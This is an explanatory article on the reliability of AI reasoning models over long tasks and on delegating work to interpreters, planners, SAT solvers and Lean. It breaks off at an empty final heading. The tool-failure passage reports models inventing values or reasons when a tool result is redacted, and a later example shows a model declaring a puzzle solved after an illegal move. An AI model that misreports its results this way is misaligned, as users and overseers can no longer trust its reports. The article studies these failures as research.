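# How reliably AI reasoning models solve new, complex problems, and how dependable it is to hand the work to code and symbolic solvers

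## What reasoning models and symbolic tools do, and what reliability means

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before giving an answer. The first appeared in 2024, and people now use them for mathematics, programming, research and office work. Many can also hand part of a problem to a symbolic tool, a program that follows exact rules, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker. Opinion on how well this works has shifted. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers at Apple described a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, and that reasoning models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. These results may be compatible, but explaining why requires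 some understanding of how the models work and more exact terms than "can" and "cannot".

### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts existing text well. A likely continuation is often true, but no separate step checks whether it is.

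A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. Each pass through the model does a limited amount of computation, so a model that must answer at once can do little. Writing out the working allows more passes, and it also stores partial results, because every later token depends on the text so far. The effect is large. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers and asked for a running total as the words came in. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four look-ups and additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100, and GPT-5 with thinking switched on managed more than 2,100.

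Asking an ordinary model to work step by step already brings some of this benefit. Reinforcement learning set reasoning models apart. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring program rewards the good attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar text more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can score the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to newer models, describes how DeepSeek trained the experimental R1-Zero this way, with no worked examples to imitate. Simple rule-based checks compared its final answer with the known one, or ran its code, and checked the format. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the method needs hard questions, a reliable verifier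 and enough computing power, and habits such as self-checking emerged during training without being explicitly programmed.

When training rewards only the final answer, a chain of reasoning with a faulty step still gets the full reward if the answer is right. This kind of training also can't use problems whose answers no program can check.

### One puzzle, four tools

An old river puzzle is small enough to illustrate four kinds of symbolic tool. A farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and only one of them at a time. Without the farmer present, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage can each be on either bank, which makes 16 arrangements, 10 of them safe. The shortest solution takes seven crossings: goat over, return alone, wolf over, goat back, cabbage over, return alone, goat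 over.

A Python interpreter runs programs written in Python. For the puzzle, a person or a model writes a short search program that starts from the opening arrangement, lists every possible crossing, discards the unsafe results and continues from the rest until everything is across. The interpreter is guaranteed to execute the program as written, but it doesn't check whether the program describes the puzzle correctly. If the program omits the rule about the goat and the cabbage, it still runs without an error message and prints a five-crossing plan that lets the goat eat the cabbage.

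A classical planner takes a description of the problem instead of a program. The user usually writes it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, listing the starting facts, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions and effects. Rutgers University's *Planning Example for Wolf/Goat/Cabbage* (2017) sets up this puzzle for students. The planner then searches for a plan, and the same planner will accept any other problem written in the language. A tool is sound if whatever it certifies follows from the input it was given, so every plan a sound planner returns reaches the goal, provided the actions behave as described. A complete planner will also find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. However, Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns that some planners require the arguments of an action to be different objects,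 so a user who overlooks the rule may find a solvable problem unsolvable.

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, determines whether a set of true-or-false variables can take values that meet every constraint in a list. For the puzzle, the variables can record whether the wolf, the goat, the cabbage and the farmer are each across at the start and after each crossing. Seven crossings give eight moments, and so 32 variables. One constraint requires the farmer to be present whenever the wolf and the goat are on the same bank, and others describe how the boat moves. Given seven crossings, the solver returns values that can be read as a plan. With five, it returns "unsatisfiable", which is a stronger result than a failed search because it rules out every five-crossing plan. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") extends this method to arithmetic and other structures, and could handle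 a boat with a weight limit. A sound solver's result holds for the constraints it received, but a solver may also run out of time or return "unknown".

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. In a discussion of the river puzzle on the Lean community's chat (Commelin, Hoek and Avigad, 2019), Johan Commelin posted a solution as a theorem whose proof is a list of seven boat trips. The kernel accepts such a proof only if each step follows from the definitions. The theorem establishes that the crossing is possible, but proving that seven trips is the minimum would require a separate theorem.

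The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. Lean's ordinary check mark shows that the kernel accepted a proof based on the current definitions and axioms, but it appears even if the proof relies on an unfinished earlier result. Another command reveals such gaps by listing the axioms a proof relies on. Lean cannot test whether new axioms are consistent, so in the manual's example, a user who declares a false axiom can then prove that 2 = 5. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that someone write the theorem statement separately, in a trusted environment, and then use a tool to compare it with what the proof establishes. The manual lists human error in that statement as a remaining risk.

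### Solving once, solving every time, solving something new

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. Success can be measured in three ways. Pass@1, or accuracy on one attempt, is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") requires all *k* to succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer service system that works only some of the time is not much use.

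If a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and all three times with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Over 20 attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, but has only about a 12% chance of succeeding every time. A model that always solves 90% of problems and never solves the other 10% has the same accuracy, but the share of problems it solves at least once and the share it solves every time both stay at 90%, however many attempts it makes. Repeated attempts therefore help only with the first model.

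Real models fall in between. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times, so most of its successes came from tasks it handles dependably. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts and solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Rankings can reverse depending on whether models must solve a task once or every time. In *Bank-World* (2026), with eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, Gemini solved 19 at least once and none every time, while Opus solved 17 at least once and six every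 time.

The right measure depends on whether something can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try a hundred times and keep a proof that passes, so pass@k is the right measure. When each attempt takes effect immediately, as with a payment, pass^k is closer to what the user experiences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its output, but unacceptable working alone. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that consistency and related qualities had improved much less than accuracy.

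These measures are all taken on a fixed set of problems, so they can't establish how well a model will do on out-of-distribution problems, which differ in kind or size from those in its training data. A model might solve a familiar puzzle 20 times out of 20 because its training data included the solution. Even a change of setting can lower performance. In the trials by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks and 8.3% of attempts at car insurance tasks, although both sets required the same general work of looking up records, applying a policy and updating a database.

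### Why length matters

A problem's depth is the number of steps it requires, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no mistake is repaired, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
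|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same formula gives the length at which success drops to a chosen level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. A model with 99% accuracy per step has even odds of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has even odds of completing about 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that an improvement too small to notice on short tests can multiply the length of task a model completes. The formula also implies that a model that looks nearly perfect on single steps may be useless over a thousand.

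Real systems can do worse or better than this baseline calculation. They do worse if error rates grow with depth. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which sets out the same calculation, notes that models can also notice and repair mistakes. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed individual segments of a software workflow 94.9% of the time, which predicts about 35% success over a chain of 20. Its actual success rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference is an artefact of the benchmark not re-grading every intermediate step in the chains, but part reflects real competence.

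The table also shows why symbolic tools are attractive. A Python interpreter can do a million additions with an error rate of practically zero, so moving the long mechanical part of a problem into such a tool removes most of the steps from the calculation.

### The four stages of delegation

Delegation means that a model hands part of a problem to a symbolic tool and uses the result. The model first decides whether to use a tool, then translates the problem into a form the tool accepts. The tool executes, and the model reads the result and builds its answer on it. The tool's guarantee covers only the execution. If the model gets each of its three stages right 97% of the time, independently, the outcome is correct only about 91% of the time, even with a flawless tool.

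Models are mediocre at identifying when a tool would help. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers without a tool, with a compulsory tool and with the choice left to the model. On questions about entities such as people and places, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it could choose. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only when that improved the answer, but this is an upper limit because it requires knowing the results in advance. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports both needless and missed calls by smaller open models on arithmetic. Qwen3-8B called the tool needlessly in 38.2% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed in 39.0%.

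Leaving out the cabbage rule would be a mistake in stating the problem. Experiments by Wu and colleagues with a calculator also illustrate the difficulty of this step. On bare multiplications, successful use of the calculator usually removed the arithmetic errors. On word problems with large numbers, where the model had to work out what to calculate, the calculator brought both improvements and new mistakes. Mistranslated problems are harder to catch than malformed ones, which a tool will often reject.

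The last stage, in which the model reports the tool's result, can also go wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then returned nothing usable. When the tool's reply carried an error status, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under instructions typical of a deployed system, reported the failure every time. When the status was "ok" but a redaction mark replaced the value, 45.3% of responses made up a value or invented a reason for withholding it. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall fabrication rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. The tests used database look-ups, not solvers, but a model makes the same sort of mistake when it takes an SMT solver's "unknown" to mean "no solution".

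The share of failures attributed to each stage depends a good deal on who classifies them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on about 6,900 failures by 20 models working with search engines, databases and code tools. The classifier attributed 36.7% to tool calls, including cases where the model never made one, and 63.3% to misunderstanding the task, stopping early, combining results wrongly and similar faults. Li and colleagues attributed 79.9% of failures to tool use, on average across models, but their category also included cases where an agent carried on after an unsuccessful look-up as if it had worked.

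## Mathematical models of how errors build up

The formula *pⁿ* assumes that every step is equally risky and every mistake is permanent. Researchers have changed both assumptions, with very different results. One calculation puts the limit of unaided reasoning at about 20 exact steps, while another helps explain a run of more than a million steps. Both assume that the network inside a language model can carry out such multi-step reasoning, a question that a separate body of theory examines.

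### What a transformer can compute, and what training finds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, giving some more weight than others. Because the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the problem, a single pass can do only a limited number of operations one after another. Theorists make this limit precise by comparing transformers with a class of circuits called TC⁰, which also have a fixed number of layers and whose gates can take majority votes among their inputs. These circuits can compute anything that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute in one pass. Theorists believe they cannot solve certain problems, and a standard example is tracking the order of five objects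 through a long series of shuffles.

A chain of thought gets around this limit because the model can write down the order after each shuffle and then apply only the next shuffle. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites three groups who proved that a chain of thought takes transformers beyond TC⁰ to problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

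These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, TC⁰ circuits can multiply, so the circuit limit gives no reason for a transformer to fail at multiplication. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, prove that if a transformer is trained to write the product directly, the number of updates needed by gradient descent, the standard training method, would grow exponentially with the number of digits. They cite an experiment by Liu and Low in which the same kind of training succeeded once the examples included intermediate steps.

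But worked examples don't always help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a problem whose input is a list of 2*n* numbers, each +1 or −1. The first step of the working is the product of *n* of them, but the model isn't told which *n*. Each later step multiplies the previous result by one more number from the list. The model learns the later steps quickly because each depends on only two numbers, but learning the first step would take exponentially many updates. In training, the examples supply the correct first step, so the model looks almost perfect on the rest. Working alone, it guesses the first step, gets it wrong about half the time and carries the mistake through to the answer. Accuracy measured with the correct earlier steps supplied can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on its own.

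### A formula for errors that grow with depth

Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate itself rises as a chain of thought gets longer. Their explanation is that attention spreads over more and more text and picks out the current state of the problem less sharply. They restrict the claim to deterministic state tracking, where there is exactly one correct state after each step and any slip counts as failure. The error rate at step *d* is

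*e*(*d*) = *e*₀ + *g·d*/*L*

Here *e*₀ is the basic error rate, *g* sets how fast attention degrades, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention keeps a usable record of the state. If every earlier step was correct, step *i* is correct with probability 1 − *e*(*i*), and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of an error-free trace. Since 1 − *x* is never more than exp(−*x*), the product over *m* steps has a simple upper bound:

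P(no errors in *m* steps) ≤ exp(−*m·e*₀ − *g·m*(*m* + 1)/2*L*)

The first term in the exponent is what a constant error rate would give. The second grows roughly with the square of the depth. Setting the bound equal to a target success rate *s*, and replacing *m*(*m* + 1) by *m*², leaves a quadratic equation. Its solution is the depth at which the bound falls to the target, which Guo and colleagues call the deterministic horizon:

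*d\** = (−*e*₀*L* + √(*e*₀²*L*² + 2*gL* ln(1/*s*))) / *g*

The values used for GPT-4o are *e*₀ = 0.02, *g* = 0.15 and *L* = 150. The error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 5% at step 30. *e*₀*L* is 3 and 2*gL* is 45. For a 50% chance of success, the square root is √(9 + 45 × 0.693), or 6.34, and the horizon is 3.34/0.15, or about 22 steps. For a 95% chance, ln(1/*s*) is 0.051 and the horizon drops to about 2.4 steps.

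With a constant 2% error rate, the same two horizons would be about 35 steps for 50% reliability and 2.6 steps for 95%. Growth in the error rate matters a good deal if 50% reliability is acceptable, but hardly at all if 95% is required, because the basic error rate alone lowers reliability to 95% within three steps.

### Twelve models, with and without a solver

In the main test by Guo and colleagues, a model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 elements into another by swapping neighbouring elements. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed, which ranges from 1 to 60. A program applies the model's swaps to the starting order and checks whether the result matches the target, with no partial credit. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, twelve models from six organisations solved between 17% and 42% unaided, and between 76% and 94% when they could call an exact solver. For GPT-4o,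 the gap between unaided and solver-assisted results widens with depth.

| Minimum number of swaps | Unaided | Told the minimum number | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 82.3% |

Because the solver is exact, Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures (6–24%) to interface errors, such as badly formatted calls and mistakes in copying the plan. Smaller models made more of these errors. The decline from 94% to 82% fits this explanation, since a longer plan gives the model more to copy. The researchers also found similar gaps on seven other sets of tasks, including locating software bugs, navigating websites and writing database queries.

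Guo and colleagues then tried to establish why the unaided models failed. One possibility was that the models can track the state but tend to write chains of thought of the wrong length. If so, better prompts or training should recover much of the lost accuracy. A prompt encouraging longer reasoning added only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, while telling the models the minimum number of swaps added 5.7 points on average. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length. Its accuracy on problems deeper than 20 swaps rose by 0.9 points, from 18.4% to 19.3%. They had reasoned that the gain would be at least 5 points, a threshold they set themselves, if the models were simply choosing the wrong length. They took the smaller gain as support for the view that the architecture limits accuracy.

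### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues write in their conference slides that attention "can no longer track state" past about 20 exact steps. In their paper, they word this more cautiously, and their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the slides.

Guo and colleagues estimated *e*₀ and the ratio *g*/*L* from GPT-4o's results and set the individual values of *g* and *L* by assumption. The formula's close match to those same results, such as 35% against GPT-4o's actual score of 34% at depth 30, is therefore not a successful prediction. A constant error rate fits the data much worse, which is decent evidence that errors become more frequent with depth, but not evidence about the cause. A formula with an extra squared term fits even better than this one.

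The proposed curve also fits Llama-3.3-70B badly. The model reportedly drops to 50% accuracy at 28 steps, yet it averages only 24.6% on problems deeper than 20 steps. Any curve of the proposed form that passes through 50% at 28 steps would average at least about 37% over the paper's mix of those problems.

The theoretical argument for a ceiling is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how much information one attention layer can read. With rough estimates of GPT-4o's dimensions, the limit is about 18,400 bits, while specifying an ordering of 16 elements takes about 44. Total capacity therefore does not explain the models' failures, as the researchers acknowledge. They propose instead that the usable information per step shrinks as the text grows, but say that rigorously linking this idea to the capacity limit remains an open problem. They measured attention spreading out as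 reasoning went on, but estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the key parts of the text, which they did not measure.

The training experiment is also weak evidence. It involved a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. The results by depth also fit the formula poorly. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 92.7% on problems of up to 10 swaps, but by only 0.2 points on problems beyond 40. In the formula, a lower basic error rate multiplies the chance of success by a factor that grows with depth. The improvement on the shallowest problems implies an error rate roughly 1.3 percentage points lower per step, which would raise accuracy at 45 steps from about 6% to about 11%. The extra training seems to have helped much less on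 long problems than on short ones, which might reflect the architecture or the amount and kind of training.

The reasoning models in the test ran at medium effort, so their measured horizons are lower bounds. o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3. Guo and colleagues suggest that its way of reasoning extends the horizon beyond what the architecture alone would predict. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept running totals for far more than 31 steps, and reasoning models have also produced valid plans of over a thousand steps. A running total is easier to track than an ordering of 16 elements, so the horizon may well be real for particular models and tasks, but 20 to 30 exact steps can't be a general limit on transformers.

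The advice to delegate still holds despite this criticism, because it does not depend on there being a ceiling. GPT-4o did better with the solver at every depth tested, even the shallowest.

### Recovering from mistakes

The bound applies to traces without any errors, but a model that repairs its mistakes can reach a correct answer without an error-free trace. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and that a model on the wrong track gets back with probability *r*. The chance of being on the right track then settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With a 2% error rate and no repair, only 13% of attempts are still correct after 100 steps. With a 10% chance of repair at each step, the figure levels off at about 83%, however long the problem is. Accuracy on long problems therefore depends heavily on how large *r* is in practice.

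Guo and colleagues found that the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, so mistakes cluster. These rates don't show how often a model returned to the true state, because a model that correctly applies a swap to a wrong ordering makes no new mistake but still has the wrong ordering. In the paper's example trace, the model misplaces two elements and the next step carries the wrong order forward.

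A model may detect a problem and still fail to fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The task was to make one move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player transfers a stack of disks between three pegs, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, so it counted three legal moves, although its instructions specified exactly one. It flagged the contradiction and raised the possibility of a mistake. It then went through the pegs again, made the same error, and kept repeating this cycle until it reached the length limit.

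Recovering from errors is probably hard to learn from ordinary text. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that textbooks and published solutions show the successful path and leave out the false starts, so a model trained to imitate them sees few examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own mistakes, but it depends on occasional success. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and its chance of solving it on each attempt is far below one in 16, usually every attempt fails and there is nothing to reward.

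*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) studies recovery directly by altering a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue. This lets researchers choose where to disturb the reasoning, but a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than one the model would have made itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua raise the similar concern that a student model trained on a teacher's recoveries may still be unprepared for its own kinds of mistake.

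### Voting on every step

Meyerson and colleagues use a method that doesn't require the model to detect errors. They divide a task into single steps, give each step to a fresh call of the model, and repeat the query until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. The system then accepts that answer and moves to the next step.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to a single rival. The correct answer gets each vote with probability *p* and the rival with probability 1 − *p*. For every sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the rival *k* ahead, and the first is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ* times as likely as the second. The chance of choosing correctly is therefore

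P(correct step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *n*. With *p* = 99%, a million steps decided by single answers would almost certainly include an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes at each step gives a roughly one in three chance of no errors, and a lead of four gives about 99%. To reach 95% overall, the required lead is three votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion. The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step once *p* is comfortably above one half.

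This works only if each vote covers a small step. If each call had to produce 1,000 steps, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence. At 99% accuracy per step, voting on whole sequences would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single steps, according to the formula by Meyerson and colleagues.

The researchers tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. From trial runs, the researchers calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. The system also threw away any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of confusion. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong around 10%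 of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system completed every move correctly.

In preliminary tests, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, which bears on the supposed ceiling. An ordinary program puts the current state in the prompt for each fresh call, so the model doesn't have to search for it in a long history. The steady error rate is compatible with the idea that long chains of thought make errors more frequent. It also means the problem is avoidable without handing the calculation itself to a solver.

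However, the method depends on the researchers supplying the strategy, a simple rule that determines every move, and defining the steps in advance. Voting corrects mistakes in carrying out a strategy, but it can't correct a wrong strategy, because every voter follows it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, which they chose as a test of execution. In a preliminary experiment, they let the system work out for itself how to break multiplication into steps. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, which is promising, although the steps in multiplication are still fairly obvious.

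The correct answer must also be more likely than any particular wrong one, and errors must be reasonably independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. At move 10,241 of the full run, however, some responses tried to place disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of another peg under ten smaller disks. The system needed 18 votes to settle on the right move. If the wrong move had been more likely than the right one, extra votes would have made the mistake more certain. The formula treats *p* as the same for every step, but one step with *p* below one half is enough to spoil a long task.

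### Search with a fixed chance of progress

Many problems have no known strategy. Someone looking for a proof, for example, tries an approach, discovers several steps later that it doesn't work, and goes back. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse this kind of reasoning as a search through a tree of partial solutions. They prove that the search can succeed even when most individual steps are wrong, as long as the chance of a correct next step stays above a fixed minimum.

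If the floor is *f* and the limit on a solution's length is *T*, a model that may try each step up to ln(*T*/*δ*)/*f* times, rounded up, finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4*δ*. With a floor of 20%, a limit of 100 steps and a *δ* of 0.01, the model needs at most 47 attempts at each step for a success rate of at least 96%, and it runs into no more than 4,554 dead ends. Without search, the chance of getting 99 steps in a row right at 20% each is practically zero.

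The guarantee also requires a validator and an ability to backtrack to the right place. A validator is a reliable way of recognising a correct solution, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume one is available because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. A proof checker can do this for a formal proof, but many practical problems have nothing comparable. Always backtracking a single step can take exponentially long when the mistake happened much earlier, so the model must learn to identify the last sound step in a failed attempt. In the example above, the basic version of the proof holds only if the model gets this wrong in no more than about one case in 100,000. A relaxed version holds even if the model sometimes doesn't go back far enough, as long as it very rarely goes back too far.

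Under these conditions, GPT-4o's performance on the swapping problems looks much less like evidence of a fundamental barrier. Even at step 30, the formula by Guo and colleagues gives it a 95% chance of a correct step, far above any minimum that search would need. Its accuracy collapses because nothing catches the wrong steps, and a simple program could catch them in swapping problems.

It is less clear whether *f*, the chance of a correct step, stays above a fixed minimum on problems that require ideas. The number of attempts needed at each step is inversely proportional to *f*, so if *f* halved every ten steps, the hundredth step would need about a thousand times as many attempts as the first. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured this chance on unfamiliar logic-circuit problems and found that it fell steeply with depth in small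 models and less steeply in frontier models.

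## Puzzle experiments with adjustable difficulty

Researchers use puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, to measure how a model's accuracy changes as a problem gets longer. The rules are the same with ten disks as with three, so if a model solves the small version and fails the large one, unfamiliar rules are unlikely to be the reason. A short program can also check each move and find the first mistake. Since 2025, however, researchers have disagreed about what the failures mean.

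### Apple's four puzzles

The dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start at opposite ends of a line with one empty space between them. The player swaps their sides by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over a checker of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a new order, moving only the top block of a stack.

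The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model it was built on. They chose these pairs because outsiders can read their reasoning, and added o3-mini for tests that needed only the final answer. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and had to list every move. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal one made the attempt a failure. The solution didn't have to be the shortest.

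On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though at slightly larger sizes for the reasoning models. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Twenty-five attempts give a fairly rough estimate, since a model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, but the drop was much larger than that.

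Models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse, and then wrote less, although most were well below the token limit. This drop in length was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after several wrong attempts, and on the largest puzzles it never found one.

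Shojaee and colleagues gave models pseudocode for the standard recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. They expected this to help, but accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This is decent evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. However, a recursive method requires the model to keep track of which sub-task it is in. The rule in the million-move experiment by Meyerson and colleagues was easier to apply because it determined each move from the previous move and the current position.

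The researchers found no gain from pseudocode in Checker Jumping either, but the pseudocode for that puzzle was a method of trying every possible move and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the model follows instructions.

Models also first went wrong at very different points in different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking typically made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, and it solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, its moves were correct only up to about move 4.

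### What the Tower of Hanoi demands

The formula for compounding errors, *pⁿ*, gives a baseline for the Hanoi results. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so a model needs an accuracy of 0.5^(1/1,023) per move to have even odds of finishing. Its error rate must be about 0.07%, or one mistake in roughly 1,500 moves. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and halves the error rate that gives even odds. The last column of the table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple paper.

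| Disks | Moves | Error rate per move for even odds | Tokens to list the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.2% | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 0.54% | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.27% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.068% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.017% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.0085% | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0.0021% | 327,670 |

A model's accuracy can fall sharply as puzzles get longer, even if its error rate per move stays constant. With a 0.5% chance of error on each move, a model would solve 86% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and under 1% with ten. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that Shojaee and colleagues never compared their results with a constant-error baseline.

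The comparison only partly explains the results. If "almost every time" means 95% at five disks, the same error rate per move would give about 66% at eight disks, but Claude's accuracy there was close to zero. Its first mistake came around move 40 or 50 of the 255, which is much too early for a model that rarely makes a mistake in 31 moves. With 12 disks, it sometimes failed before move 50, although with ten it got past 100. The first 50 moves are equally deep in both puzzles, so errors becoming more frequent with depth can't fully explain the difference. Larger puzzles seem to have made the model less accurate from the start. This may be partly because models wrote shorter working near the point of collapse, but the experiment doesn't test that.

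Random token choice was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

A model may continue after an error without detecting it. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its thinking mode off. The model made an illegal move at move 23, continued, and gave the puzzle as complete at move 63, although solving it takes at least 127 moves.

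### Objections and replies

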